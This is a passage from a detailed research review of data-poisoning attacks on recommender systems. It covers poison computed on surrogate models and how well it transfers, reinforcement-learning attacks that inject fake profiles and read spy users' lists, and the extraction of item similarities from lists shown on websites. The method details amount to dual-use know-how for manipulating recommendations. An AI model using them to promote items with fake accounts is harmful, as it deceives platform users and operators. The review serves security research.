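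In the camping shop's table, Ema and the two fake accounts each have a 1 in the teapot's column. Dev and the fake accounts all bought the tent, so the network can learn from the tent's column that a purchase by Fake 1 goes with a purchase by Dev. When the network rebuilds the teapot's column, the 1 in Fake 1's row then raises Dev's predicted score. The fake purchase is part of the input, so it changes the score even with the parameters fixed. The attacker therefore gets a usable gradient without unrolling the training, although this gradient omits the effect of the fake purchases on the parameters.

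### From the surrogate to the victim

Any gradient the attacker computes is for the surrogate. Tang and colleagues write only that they hope the resulting profiles will also work on the victim. Xie and colleagues used this attack to make the WRMF poison that was less effective on BPR and LightGCN. They call the assumption that the profiles will transfer "wishful" and later add a third level to the optimisation to address it.

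Fake profiles computed on a surrogate may also work on the target recommender, because they change which items occur together in the data, and every collaborative filtering model learns from that. Mao and colleagues make this argument for their own attack, which also computes its profiles on a surrogate.

But the optimisation can raise the target's score on the surrogate by exploiting quirks that no other model shares. A more exact gradient could therefore make the profiles more effective in general, or only against WRMF. The synthetic test cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it measured exposure only on WRMF. Tang and colleagues made a first attempt to find out by testing several victim models on the Gowalla check-ins.

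## First tests of whether poison transfers between architectures, 2019–2021

In the Gowalla experiment, Tang and colleagues trained several victim models on the same fake check-ins. When the attacker promoted five popular venues, the share of real users with at least one of them in their top 50 rose almost three times as much on the autoencoder ItemAE as on NCF, the neural network model. It rose from 10.43% to 12.68% on ItemAE, a gain of 2.25 percentage points, and from 11.77% to 12.54% on NCF, a gain of 0.77 points. The two models look equally vulnerable if only the shares after the attack are compared, because NCF started higher.

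### Measuring transfer

Lift corrects for the different starting levels, but it doesn't show whether the surrogate helped. Every fake profile that contains the target item adds a click or a top rating to it, so the target may rise even if the attacker picks the rest of the profile at random. To isolate the surrogate's contribution, a researcher has to compare the surrogate-based attack with a rule-based one that uses the same number of accounts against the same victim. Comparing the surrogate-based attack with one designed on the victim itself shows how much the attacker lost by not knowing the model.

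Suppose that on a victim model, rule-made profiles produce a lift of 1 point, profiles computed on a surrogate produce 3, and profiles computed on the victim produce 5. Using the surrogate adds 2 points over the rule-made profiles, half of the 4 that full knowledge of the victim would add.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what the loss depends on for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. If the attacker can change the poison only by a small, fixed amount, then approximately

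effect of the transferred attack ÷ effect of an attack designed on the victim = cos θ

where θ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. If both gradients point the same way, nothing is lost. At 60 degrees the attacker keeps half the effect, and at 90 degrees none of it. The formula is only a rough guide for recommenders, since a fake click is either there or not and can't be made small.

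In some of their poisoning experiments, Demontis and colleagues did more damage with poison made on a surrogate than with poison made on the victim, although the formula implies that an attack designed on the victim is the best possible one. They think a smoother surrogate can help the optimiser avoid getting stuck at a poor solution. An attack designed on the victim is therefore a useful benchmark but not a strict upper limit on the damage.

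### The Gowalla experiment

Tang and colleagues computed the fake profiles in three ways: on WRMF trained by gradient descent, on WRMF trained by alternating least squares, and on ItemAE. As before, the attacker had 131 fake accounts for about 13,100 real users. Besides NCF and ItemAE, the victims included three models that make recommendations quite differently:

- Mult-VAE, an autoencoder that compresses and rebuilds a user's whole history.
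- CML (collaborative metric learning), which places users and items in a space and recommends the items nearest to the user.
- ItemCF, an item-based nearest-neighbour model.

The poison did transfer, and profiles from WRMF trained by gradient descent transferred better than profiles from WRMF trained by alternating least squares. The surrogate has the same model and loss in both cases and affects the victim only through the resulting clicks, so the difference probably comes from the quality of the attacker's gradient. Alternating least squares fixes the items' numbers and solves exactly for the users' numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats. The usual formula for the attacker's gradient covers only the last of these solutions, whereas with gradient descent the attacker can unroll all the training steps.

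The synthetic test of unrolling left open whether a more exact gradient makes better poison in general or only exploits WRMF more thoroughly. This comparison offers some evidence, because if the gradient only exploited WRMF, its advantage should have vanished on other models. But the two training methods may also arrive at different parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient.

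Tang and colleagues break down the results for the gradient-descent surrogate by the popularity of the target venues. The lifts were small. On ItemAE, the lift was 2.25 points, or about 295 people spread over five venues. On NCF, it was 0.77 points, or about 100 people, which is fewer than the number of fake accounts.

The main limitation they found was that the attack was weaker for unpopular items. This matters in practice because sellers whose products few people see usually have the most reason to cheat. NCF was an exception, with the least popular venues gaining 1.57 points, twice as much as the most popular ones. So neither the victim model nor the item's popularity is enough on its own to predict the lift.

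### A case where the surrogate added nothing

Two papers had already tested poison on a victim model that differed from the surrogate, although Tang and colleagues describe earlier research as using the same model for both. The two papers also ran rule-based attacks on the new victim.

In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, researchers optimised fake profiles on a recommender that ranks items by random walks between users and the items they rated, then tested the same profiles on a matrix factorisation model. Each fake account gave the target item the top rating and rated ten other items. The table shows HR@10 with a 1% budget, averaged over ten random targets.

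| Fake profiles | Amazon videos, graph-based model | Amazon videos, matrix factorisation | MovieLens, graph-based model | MovieLens, matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19% | 0.01% | 0.22% | 1.04% |
| Random attack | 3.77% | 41.42% | 0.30% | 1.25% |
| Average attack | 3.97% | 41.49% | 0.30% | 1.25% |
| Optimised | 6.25% | 41.58% | 0.69% | 1.24% |

The 4,000-fold increase mentioned earlier, a lift of more than 41 points, occurred with matrix factorisation on the video data. Randomly filled profiles did just as well there, so the optimisation contributed almost nothing. The optimised profiles were clearly better than random ones on the graph-based model, for which the attacker had computed them.

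According to the paper, the fake accounts give the target many ratings, so matrix factorisation recommends it widely. The numbers fit this explanation. The video dataset has fewer than five ratings per item on average, and a 1% budget adds about 50 top ratings to a single item. With half as many accounts, the hit ratio on matrix factorisation was only about 3%, whichever attack supplied the profiles.

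On MovieLens, which is much denser, the choice of items began to matter at larger budgets. With 5% fake users, optimised profiles lifted the target by 1.22 points on matrix factorisation, and random ones lifted it by 0.94. Because random profiles produced most of the same lift, the optimised result alone exaggerates how well poison made on a graph-based surrogate transfers.

### From nearest neighbours to BPR and NCF

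Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, got a more encouraging result for the attacker. Their attack, UNAttack, computes fake profiles on a user-based nearest-neighbour model. For a real user u and a fake user f, the attacker minimises

(1 − λ) × Σ σ(s(u,v) − s(u,f)) + λ × Σ σ(p(u,i) − p(u,t))

Here s is the similarity between two users. The first sum runs over u's current 30 nearest neighbours v and shrinks as the fake user becomes more similar to u than those neighbours are. The second sum runs over the items i in u's recommendation list and shrinks as the predicted preference p for the target t rises above the predicted preferences for those items. The function σ turns each difference into a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the balance between the two sums.

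The attacker creates the fake users one at a time. Each gives the target the top rating and also rates as many of the items that score highest in the optimisation as an average real user rates. Chen and colleagues then trained BPR matrix factorisation and NCF on the poisoned data. Neither model keeps a list of neighbours, so the first half of the attacker's objective has no direct counterpart in them.

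Their best rule-based baseline adapts Yang and colleagues' co-visitation attack and favours items that real users often rate together with the target. The table shows the increase in HR@20, in percentage points, with 2% fake users.

| Dataset | Attack | Nearest-neighbour model | BPR | NCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | Co-visitation | 2.6 | 21.5 | 9.7 |
| FilmTrust | UNAttack | 12.2 | 25.5 | 22.1 |
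| MovieLens | Co-visitation | 4.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| MovieLens | UNAttack | 8.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Amazon videos | Co-visitation | 10.0 | 34.1 | 16.0 |
| Amazon videos | UNAttack | 17.6 | 40.5 | 32.1 |

UNAttack outperformed the co-visitation attack in every comparison, so the advantage of optimisation transferred between models here, though its size varied widely. On FilmTrust, a small film-rating dataset, UNAttack produced almost five times the co-visitation attack's lift on the nearest-neighbour model but only about 1.2 times on BPR, so an attacker facing BPR could have achieved most of the effect without a surrogate. Against NCF, UNAttack produced roughly twice the co-visitation attack's lift on all three datasets.

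The effect of changing the victim also depended on the data. On FilmTrust and the Amazon videos, the transferred profiles lifted the target more on the new models than on the original nearest-neighbour model. On MovieLens, they lost more than three-quarters of their lift. Chen and colleagues note that dense datasets are harder to attack, and the average MovieLens user has 106 ratings, compared with 23 on FilmTrust and 10 on Amazon. These comparisons are approximate because the nearest-neighbour results are for randomly drawn targets, and Chen and colleagues don't state how they chose the targets for the transfer test. They also didn't run an attack designed on BPR or NCF, so it's unclear how much more a fully informed attacker could have achieved.

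Chen and colleagues suggest that the poison transfers because different collaborative filtering models learn similar correlations from users' histories, and Mao and colleagues later gave much the same explanation. If that is right, the choice of accompanying items should also matter on the new victim, and on FilmTrust it did. Randomly filled profiles lifted the target by only 0.7 points on BPR, compared with 21.5 for profiles filled with items that real users rate together with the target. But the accompanying items made no difference in the video experiment with matrix factorisation, so shared correlations can't fully explain the transfer. Sometimes the poison transfers because it makes the target one of the most rated items in a sparse catalogue.

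Some of the paper's conclusions look different when restated as lift. On the Amazon data, UNAttack multiplied exposure by about 59 for NCF and 123 for BPR, so Chen and colleagues judge NCF more robust. But BPR's lift was only about a quarter larger than NCF's.

They also report that UNAttack helps little-known items far more than random ones. On the nearest-neighbour model, with FilmTrust data and 1% fake users, exposure rose to 827 times its clean level for items with fewer than five ratings and to about 15 times for random items. In percentage points, however, the gains were nearly equal, at 8.3 and 8.2 respectively.

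### Changing the layers but not the model

In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) attacked NeuMF, a form of NCF that has two branches and combines their outputs to make its prediction. One branch multiplies a user's numbers by an item's, as in matrix factorisation, and the other passes them through several neural network layers.

The attacker trains a surrogate with an extra loss term that pushes the target item into users' recommendation lists, so that the surrogate resembles a recommender after a successful attack. The attacker does this instead of following the gradient back through training. Each fake user gets the 30 items that the surrogate predicts the user would choose, and the attacker lowers the chance of picking those items again before creating the next one.

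To test transfer, Huang and colleagues changed the number of layers in the victim's neural branch, but the attacker still knew the algorithm and had the training data. The table shows the lift in HR@10, in percentage points, with 5% fake users and randomly drawn targets. The last row shows Li and colleagues' PGA attack, which computes its profiles on matrix factorisation.

| Fake profiles | MovieLens, same layers | MovieLens, different layers | Last.fm, same layers | Last.fm, different layers |
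|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random attack | 0.53 | 0.60 | 1.92 | 1.80 |
| Huang and colleagues | 1.26 | 1.27 | 2.19 | 2.05 |
| PGA | 0.65 | 0.73 | 1.86 | 1.43 |

The attack was almost as effective when the victim model had different layers. On music data from Last.fm, Huang and colleagues report that it increased the share of users shown the target items about 22.8 times with different layers and 9.1 times with the same ones. The first figure is higher only because the altered model had shown the targets to fewer users before the attack (0.09% instead of 0.24%).

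This experiment is weaker evidence of transfer than the others because the surrogate and victim differed so little. They shared the matrix factorisation branch, the method of combining the two branches, the loss and the data. Demontis and colleagues found that poison tends to transfer best when surrogate and victim are of similar complexity and their gradients align, and two versions of NeuMF are about as similar as two different models can be. An attacker who knows that a site runs NeuMF, but not how many layers it has, already knows most of the architecture.

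The attack did poorly at small budgets, even in this easy test. With 1% fake users on Last.fm, it reached a hit ratio of 0.22%, below the random attack (0.24%), the bandwagon attack (0.25%) and PGA (0.28%). The dataset has only 701 users, so these differences amount to less than one person on average and may be due to chance, but they don't show an advantage for the surrogate.

The paper's closest test of transfer between architectures is PGA, which computes its poison against matrix factorisation. PGA barely beat random profiles on MovieLens and did worse than them on Last.fm, possibly because of how Huang and colleagues prepared the training data. As Li and colleagues designed it, PGA optimises only the ratings, but Huang and colleagues converted every rating above zero to a 1 before training NeuMF. If they kept PGA's random choice of items, that conversion erased everything the attacker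 had computed, and the result is little evidence of whether poison can transfer from matrix factorisation to a neural model.

### The state of the evidence in 2021

By 2021, researchers had good reason to think that an attacker could poison a recommender without knowing what kind of model it was. Attacks had promoted target items on models that differed substantially from the surrogate, including NCF, which two groups attacked with profiles computed on simpler models. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (2020) also tested profiles generated by a neural network on four models that predict ratings. Rule-based attacks were less consistent than these profiles but occasionally did better.

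The first tests did not establish how much exposure an attacker should expect. The lifts ranged from under one point to about 40, and the largest came from small, sparse datasets in which a few dozen accounts can transform an item's record. The attacks' weakness for unpopular items was clearest on Gowalla, and the exception for NCF may not be accidental. Huang and colleagues' victim was also a form of NCF, and unpopular targets gained about as much as random ones. With different layers and 5% fake users, unpopular targets gained 1.41 points on MovieLens, compared with 1.27 for random targets, and 1.83 on Last.fm, compared with 2.05.

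Researchers also disagreed on how to read the results. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) still called it "doubtful" that attacks tailored to one model would transfer to others, especially deep learning models. In 2026, Xie and colleagues measured the loss of effectiveness in transfer more directly and attributed it to the poison overfitting its surrogate model.

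The attackers in Chen and colleagues' work and in Huang and colleagues' transfer test also had the real interaction data, which most outsiders would lack. An attacker without that data could still check the recommendation lists after each round of fake clicks and keep whatever seemed to work.

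## Learning from recommendation lists after each injection, from 2020

From 2020, researchers used reinforcement learning to automate the trial and error of adding fake profiles and checking the resulting lists. A program called an agent makes choices, gets a number called a reward after each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to high rewards. Most of these attacks follow the same loop:

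1. The agent puts together a few fake profiles, and the attacker adds them to the site.
2. The attacker reads the recommendation lists of some other accounts under their control, called spy users.
3. The attacker computes the reward, usually the share of spy users whose top K now includes the target item.
4. The agent adjusts its choices, and the next round begins.

The agent's policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to every available choice. In its simplest form, the adjustment in step 4 is

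change in the policy's parameters = a × (reward − expected reward) × gradient of log(probability of the choices made)

where a sets the step size. If earlier rounds led the agent to expect a reward of 0.10 and the latest profiles earn 0.16, the update makes those choices more probable. If they earn 0.04, it makes them less probable. This gradient runs only through the attacker's own network, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the victim trains, let alone unroll its training steps. But each round gives the agent only one number with which to judge dozens of choices.

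### View counts as the reward

In *PoisonRec*, Song, Li and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to generate fake behaviour using very little knowledge of the target recommender. Choosing each click from the whole catalogue makes learning slow, so they arranged the items as a binary tree. The agent reaches an item through a series of two-way choices, about 15 for a catalogue of 25,000 items. They tested the attack on eight recommendation algorithms and four datasets, and report good results on various systems.

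PoisonRec can get its reward without spy users. *Adversarial Attacks for Black-box Recommender Systems via Copying Transferable Cross-domain User Profiles* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the reward as the observable number of page views on the target items. A view count covers every visitor, so it is less noisy than a few dozen recommendation lists, but it also includes people who arrive from a search or an outside link.

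In *Reverse Attack*, Zhang and colleagues object that earlier black-box attacks needed either the training data or how often the site had recommended each item over some period, which an attacker cannot always find out. How much this matters for PoisonRec depends on the site. Yang and colleagues could read view counts on YouTube but had to estimate them on Amazon. A seller who can see the traffic to their own product page would have a usable signal even if the site doesn't publish view counts.

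### Copying profiles from another platform

Fan and colleagues worried that profiles generated from scratch look different from real ones, so their attack, CopyAttack, copies real users' histories from a second platform. They tested it on a recommender trained on MovieLens data, using profiles from Flixster, another film site, and then on a larger MovieLens dataset, using profiles from Netflix. The attacker could add 30 profiles and read the recommendation lists of 50 spy users after every three additions. If the attacker goes through this budget once, it reads 500 lists over ten rounds for each target film.

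Flixster alone supplied 93,702 profiles to choose from. CopyAttack narrows the choice in three ways:

- It groups similar profiles in a tree, with a small policy network at each fork. In the three-level tree for Flixster, the agent makes three choices among about 46 branches instead of one among 93,702 profiles.
- It hides every profile that lacks the target film, so the film has to exist on both platforms.
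- A further policy network decides how much of the chosen profile to keep, from 10% to 100%, and cuts it around the target. A ten-film history cut to half its length keeps the target and the two films on either side.

Fan and colleagues also tested versions of CopyAttack without some of these parts, and attacks that choose profiles at random without using recommendation lists. Comparing the two groups roughly shows how much the feedback contributed. The table shows HR@20 for target items with fewer than ten interactions. The last column comes from their follow-up, which copied profiles from Amazon to attack a recommender for the book site Book-Crossing.

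| Profiles copied | Reads lists | MovieLens, from Flixster | MovieLens, from Netflix | Book-Crossing, from Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.8% | 4.6% | 17.8% |
| Any, at random | no | 3.9% | 4.7% | 18.6% |
| Any, chosen by the agent | yes | 3.8% | 5.0% | 22.8% |
| With the target, uncut, at random | no | 11.7% | 5.8% | 23.7% |
| With the target, uncut, chosen by the agent | yes | 8.6% | 6.6% | 27.4% |
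| With the target, cut to 70%, at random | no | 17.7% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Full CopyAttack | yes | 26.0% | 27.0% | 29.3% |

On the film data, feedback barely helped the agent decide which profiles to copy. When it could choose any profile, it did about as well as random choice, and with uncut Flixster profiles it did worse. On the book data, feedback added about 4 points in both comparisons. On films, the agent did clearly better only when it could also decide how much of each profile to keep. Much of the gain from feedback on films may therefore come from finding a good length, which is much simpler to learn than which of 93,702 people to imitate.

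In the film tests, Fan and colleagues took the same shortcut as Yue and colleagues, ranking each item against only 100 others, so an item ranked at random would reach the top 20 about 20% of the time. CopyAttack raised the hit ratios of obscure films from far below that level to slightly above it.

Counting profiles also understates the attack budget. Thirty profiles are only 0.16% of the 19,267 real users in the smaller MovieLens dataset, but the copied Flixster profiles averaged 695 films each, compared with 23 for the real users, so they added nearly 5% as many interactions as all the real users together. Profiles that long would look odd in this dataset even though they came from real Flixster users.

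Fan and colleagues also varied the number of copied profiles. As the number grew, the random attacks eventually stopped improving but CopyAttack kept improving, which they attribute to the growing number of rewards. Of their experiments, this one comes closest to measuring the effect of the number of queries. But the attacker reads the lists after every three profiles, so queries and profiles increase together and their effects cannot be separated.

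### Choosing items through public facts

*Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2022) introduced KGAttack, which does not use a second platform. It narrows the choice of items with a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as who directed a film. Every fake profile starts with the target item. To add another, the agent picks an anchor from the items already in the profile, then chooses from a pool of items at most two steps from the anchor in the graph. The pool holds 200 items from a catalogue of 3,532 films, or 50 from a catalogue of more than 300,000 books.

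The attacker could add 75 profiles of about 16 items each (4 for music) and read the lists of 50 spy users after every three profiles. One attack therefore took 25 rounds and 1,250 lists. The three profiles in a round share a single reward, so for films the attacker has only one number to evaluate more than 40 item choices. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected reward. KGAttack also uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can change the policy, so that a single lucky round does not dominate.

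The table shows HR@20 on PinSage, the graph-based recommender also attacked in the CopyAttack table. PoisonRec is included here as a competing attack.

| Fake profiles | Reads lists | Films (MovieLens) | Books (Book-Crossing) | Music (Last.fm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 19.1% | 19.3% |
| Target and random items | no | 46.4% | 70.6% | 24.2% |
| Target and random related items | no | 39.8% | 86.2% | 28.2% |
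| PoisonRec | yes | 61.0% | 93.0% | 44.2% |
| KGAttack | yes | 67.2% | 93.4% | 45.2% |

KGAttack and the attack with random related items use the same facts, but only KGAttack learns from recommendation lists. KGAttack leads by 27 points for films, 7 for books and 17 for music. This is better evidence that feedback helps than the CopyAttack results, but it doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because KGAttack also uses the graph to represent each item numerically. On books, an attacker could have achieved 90% of KGAttack's lift without reading any lists.

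PoisonRec learns from the same kind of reward without using facts from a knowledge graph, and it came within about 6 points of KGAttack on films and within 1 point on the other two datasets. The graph therefore seems to matter less than the feedback. Chen and colleagues tested KGAttack with components removed, but every version kept the reward, so those tests don't show what the recommendation lists contribute.

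PoisonRec looked much weaker in the follow-up to CopyAttack, where Fan and colleagues built their own attack on its model. With 30 profiles, it raised HR@20 by only 1.1 points on the smaller MovieLens dataset, 7.1 on the larger one and 1.2 on books, and its profiles were useless or even harmful early in the attack. Yue and colleagues also found a Q-learning attack, which uses reinforcement learning too, to be a weak baseline. An agent that starts without information about which items matter probably needs more rounds than a budget of 30 profiles allows. The review *Towards Robust Recommendation* lists low data efficiency and unstable learning among the remaining problems of reinforcement learning attacks.

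### What a round of feedback costs

The loop assumes that the lists change soon after the attacker adds the profiles. In the main CopyAttack and KGAttack experiments they changed immediately, even though the researchers had trained PinSage beforehand and frozen its parameters. PinSage computes the vector for a user or an item from its neighbours in the graph of purchases, so a fake account alters recommendations as soon as its links appear. Poisoning through retraining works differently, by changing the parameters. Fan and colleagues call the attack on the frozen model an evasion attack and think it suits services such as news sites, which react to behaviour immediately.

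Matrix factorisation and NeuMF do have to be retrained. Chen and colleagues tested KGAttack on NeuMF and on KGCN, a recommender that itself uses a knowledge graph, and retrained both on the poisoned data. KGAttack beat almost every other attack in these tests. Retraining took little compute because the researchers deliberately used light models that needed only 5 to 20 passes through the data.

Fan and colleagues call attacks that depend on retraining infeasible in practice because an outsider does not know when retraining happens. They recommend such attacks for operators who want to test their own systems. If a site retrained every week, KGAttack's 25 rounds would take almost six months. Each round of Yang and colleagues' live trials took 48 to 72 hours. At that pace, KGAttack would take 50 to 75 days, and real customers' activity would also change the lists during that time.

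Failed trials also remain in the data, because KGAttack adds each round's profiles to those from earlier rounds. The reward after round ten therefore reflects all 30 profiles, not just the latest three. A poor start can lower later rewards, and the agent may attribute them to profiles that were helping. Every trial counts towards the budget of 75, so the reported results at least reflect the early mistakes.

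It is less clear whether CopyAttack's results count the fake profiles and queries used in training. The three-level tree for Flixster has roughly 2,200 policy networks, and an agent that picks 30 profiles can use at most 61 of them. Fan and colleagues give the budget for one run but not the number of runs used to train the agent. If the agent was trained over many runs, with the victim restored to its clean state before each one, then the attack used many times more than 30 fake profiles and 500 queries and relied on resets that no live site would offer.

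CopyAttack's 50 spy users do not count towards its 30 profiles, so the attacker controls 80 accounts in all. Each spy also needs a believable history, because an empty account would not get the same recommendations as a typical customer. Chen and colleagues drew their spies from the real users in the dataset. An attacker would have to invent the histories, and the reward would then measure how well the attack works on invented users.

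Fifty lists also measure an attack's effect only coarsely. Suppose a round of profiles puts the target into the top 20 for another 2% of real users, a good result by the standards of the Gowalla experiment. On average, the target would enter one more spy's list. More than a third of the time it would enter none, and the agent's feedback would show no effect from the profiles.

Rewards would be even scarcer on a real site. In the KGAttack experiments, each spy's list ranked the target against only 100 randomly drawn items. A film ranked about 700th out of 3,532 would make the top 20 of such a list nearly half the time, but it would never make the top 20 of the whole catalogue. With complete lists, an obscure item could therefore climb hundreds of places without producing any reward. If the reward is zero in every round and the agent predicts zero, the update formula leaves the agent unchanged.

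### Moving the trials onto a surrogate

An agent can avoid these problems by practising on a local simulator of the recommender. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) took this approach in the same year as PoisonRec with LOKI, an attack on recommenders that predict a user's next item. Their later journal version, *LOKI*, gives two reasons for using a simulator: retraining the recommender takes a lot of resources, and a site restricts how often anyone can interact with it. LOKI also avoids retraining the simulator after each attempt by estimating the effect of new fake data with influence functions, which approximate how a trained model would change if its data changed slightly.

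Agate, Lo Re and colleagues (2025) object in *Model-Agnostic Poisoning Attacks on Recommender Systems via PPO* that LOKI needs full access to the training data and that its influence calculation takes too much computation for deep models. The first objection matters more here because an attacker who already has the victim's data could compute profiles directly on a surrogate, as Tang and colleagues did, and has less need for trial and error.

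CopyAttack+, the subject of Fan and colleagues' follow-up, builds its surrogate from data the attacker already holds, namely the second platform's. The surrogate is a matrix factorisation model, and the agent collects a reward from it as well as from the victim:

total reward = share of spy users who see the target on the victim + λ × share of all users who see it on the surrogate

The number λ sets the weight of the second reward. The attacker can read every list on the surrogate, so that reward is much finer than one from 50 spies. The copied profiles come from the surrogate's own training data, so the agent might learn little from adding them again. Fan and colleagues therefore add or drop a few items in each profile, about 1% of its length, before the practice injection.

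They compared this joint training with a two-stage version, in which the agent trains first on the surrogate and then on the victim. The table shows HR@20.

| Attack | MovieLens, from Flixster | MovieLens, from Netflix | Book-Crossing, from Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyAttack | 26.0% | 27.0% | 29.3% |
| Practice first, then the victim | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.2% |
| Both rewards together | 29.2% | 28.4% | 32.9% |

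Training the agent on the surrogate first added less than a point on each dataset, and using both rewards added between 1.4 and 3.6 points. Without the small changes to the copied profiles, joint training on the Netflix data reached only 25.4%, below plain CopyAttack, so a surrogate can also weaken the attack. CopyAttack+ does not reduce the number of queries, since the attacker still reads 50 lists after every three injected profiles. Fan and colleagues did not test an agent trained on the surrogate alone, which would have shown how much of the result depended on the victim's lists.

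Agate and colleagues, at the University of Palermo, did far more of the learning on the surrogate. They used film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix, and trained a simple matrix factorisation model on one platform to stand in for the victim on the other. They first narrowed the choice of profiles with a network trained by contrastive learning, which places users who chose the same target item close together and users with nothing in common far apart. The agent works with the group around the target item's users. It can add an item to a copied profile, remove one or change a rating. Its reward is the change in the hit ratio.

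The agent trained in 15 simulated recommenders in parallel, for 100,000 steps in each, and each simulation reset every 4,000 steps. At one step a day on a live site, those 1.5 million steps would take more than 4,000 years. With 3% fake users, the trained attack gave the target items an HR@10 of about 25% on NeuMF, compared with 2% for random profiles and 9.5% for profiles that tied the target to popular items, much like the bandwagon attack. The trained attack also beat both baselines on BPR.

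These results suggest that a policy learned on a simple surrogate can work on a neural victim, but Agate and colleagues are inconsistent about how much the victim's recommendation lists contributed. They write that the agent learns only from the surrogate, yet in their final phase it observes the victim's recommendations and updates its policy. They report no comparison with and without that phase. They also did not test the attack without contrastive learning or compare it with CopyAttack, so its advantage over the two simple baselines could come from any part of the method.

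An attacker who practices on a surrogate avoids the waiting, the failed profiles and the need for most of the spy users. But the attacker needs individual users' histories from a platform with many of the same items and similar customers. A competitor might have these, but an ordinary seller would not. Profiles that work on the surrogate may also fail on the victim, and reading the victim's lists was supposed to remove that uncertainty.

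Reducing a list of 20 recommended items to a reward also discards everything except whether the target appears. The other items and their order are evidence of which products the victim treats as similar, and an attacker can use them to train a surrogate, as Zhang and colleagues did in *Reverse Attack*.

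## Rebuilding item similarities from lists shown on websites, 2021

The attacker in *Reverse Attack* has no interaction data and knows only that the site uses some form of collaborative filtering. They collect recommendation lists as an ordinary visitor, train a surrogate to reproduce them, and use the surrogate to design fake profiles. Researchers call this kind of copying "model extraction". Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems*, consider it more practical than most other black-box attacks, which need outside data or have to make the victim retrain.

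### Two ways to collect lists

On sites that show similar items on each item's page, such as Amazon and Airbnb, the attacker takes a random walk through the catalogue. They open a random item's page, record the recommended items in order, move to one of them and repeat. They choose the next item at random, giving the item at rank k a weight of e^(−λk), with λ between 0.001 and 0.5. If the page recommends ten items, the attacker moves to the first about 40% of the time at the largest λ and about 10% of the time at the smallest. Zhang and colleagues call each walk a trail, and found that trails of about 20 items worked well, since shorter ones reached too few items and longer ones added noise.

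On MovieLens, where the main recommendations are personalized, the attacker opens accounts, rates random films from each one and records the recommendations. The attacker then pairs every film an account rated with every film recommended to it. These pairs are weaker evidence of similarity than the list on an item page, because an attacker who has rated ten films cannot tell which of them led to a particular recommendation.

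### A map of the items

The surrogate represents each item as a point with 128 coordinates. Unlike WRMF, it doesn't represent users, so it estimates which items the victim treats as similar but not which users will see them.

Each training step compares a key item i (the item on the page, or one the account rated) with an item j that the site recommended and an item k that it did not. The loss for the three items is

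r × [−log σ(sim(i,j) − sim(i,k)) + w × max(0, margin + dist(i,j)² − dist(i,k)²)]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two items' vectors, and dist is the straight-line distance between those vectors. When r is positive, both terms shrink as j moves closer to i than k is.

The loss uses both distance and cosine similarity because recommenders differ in how they represent similarity. On MovieLens data, with lists from item pages, a surrogate trained on distance alone had a correlation of 0.51 with CML, which also uses distance, but only 0.19 with BPR. A surrogate trained on cosine similarity alone had correlations of 0.25 with CML and 0.55 with BPR. With both measures, the correlations were 0.65 with CML and 0.56 with BPR.

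The margin depends on j's rank in the list, because it includes the logarithm of the number of items divided by that rank. With 5,000 items, this term is 8.5 for first place and 6.2 for tenth, so training pulls the first item toward i more strongly. The weight w is larger when the surrogate itself ranks j far from i, so training concentrates on the surrogate's worst mistakes.

The factor r is the account's rating of item i minus the midpoint of the scale. MovieLens ratings run from 0.5 to 5, so r ranges from −2.25 to 2.25. A negative r reverses the loss, so training pushes the recommended films away from a film the account rated poorly. For lists without ratings, r is 1.

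If a camping shop's page for a tent recommended a stove and then a lantern, training would tend to put the stove nearest the tent, the lantern a little further away, and a teapot that was not on the list beyond both.

Zhang and colleagues write that the surrogate's item similarities had a correlation above 0.5 with those of each of the five recommenders they examined. Their table, however, shows 0.48 for matrix factorisation with lists from item pages, and exactly 0.50 with lists from accounts. The other correlations range from 0.56 to 0.68. Even at 0.68, the surrogate's similarities account for less than half of the variation in the recommender's.

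The surrogate did much better at the top of the lists. On the same MovieLens dataset, it reproduced about 92% of BPR's top ten, although its correlation with BPR was only about 0.6. This is probably because the lists show only each item's nearest neighbours, and the loss ignores the order of the items outside them. An obscure target usually starts outside the lists, where there is the least evidence for fitting the surrogate.

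### From the map to fake profiles

The attacker then calculates how the map would have to change for the target items to become close neighbours of as many other items as possible. A penalty discourages large moves because they would take many fake clicks.

To turn the new map into clicks, the attacker simulates long random walks on the old and new maps, stepping from each item to a similar one, and counts how often each pair of items occurs together. The attacker then picks pairs for the fake profiles in proportion to how much their counts rise from the old map to the new one. If the tent and the teapot occur together 4 times on the old map and 10 times on the new one, they are a good pair to use. On a site that records clicks, each fake profile holds ten such pairs and 30 popular items as filler. On a ratings site, the attacker can also push two items apart by giving one the top rating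 and the other the lowest.

Like *Reverse Attack*, Yang and colleagues' co-visitation attack links items in pairs, but it uses a formula to calculate how many fake visits each pair needs. The counts in *Reverse Attack* come from walks on the surrogate and do not show how many real customers chose both items. The attacker also never simulates the victim's retraining, which avoids the bi-level problem but leaves the attacker unable to predict how far a given number of fake profiles will move the target.

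### Agreement with live sites

Zhang and colleagues collected lists from four live services and measured Agreement@K, the share of the site's top K items that also appear in the surrogate's top K. The table shows most of their results.

| Site | Items collected | Share of catalogue | Agreement@10 | Agreement@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, Manhattan | 5,000 | 25% | 97.42% | 96.14% |
| Airbnb, New York City | 10,000 | 20% | 93.54% | 88.46% |
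| Airbnb, United States | 50,000 | 7.58% | 81.25% | 65.76% |
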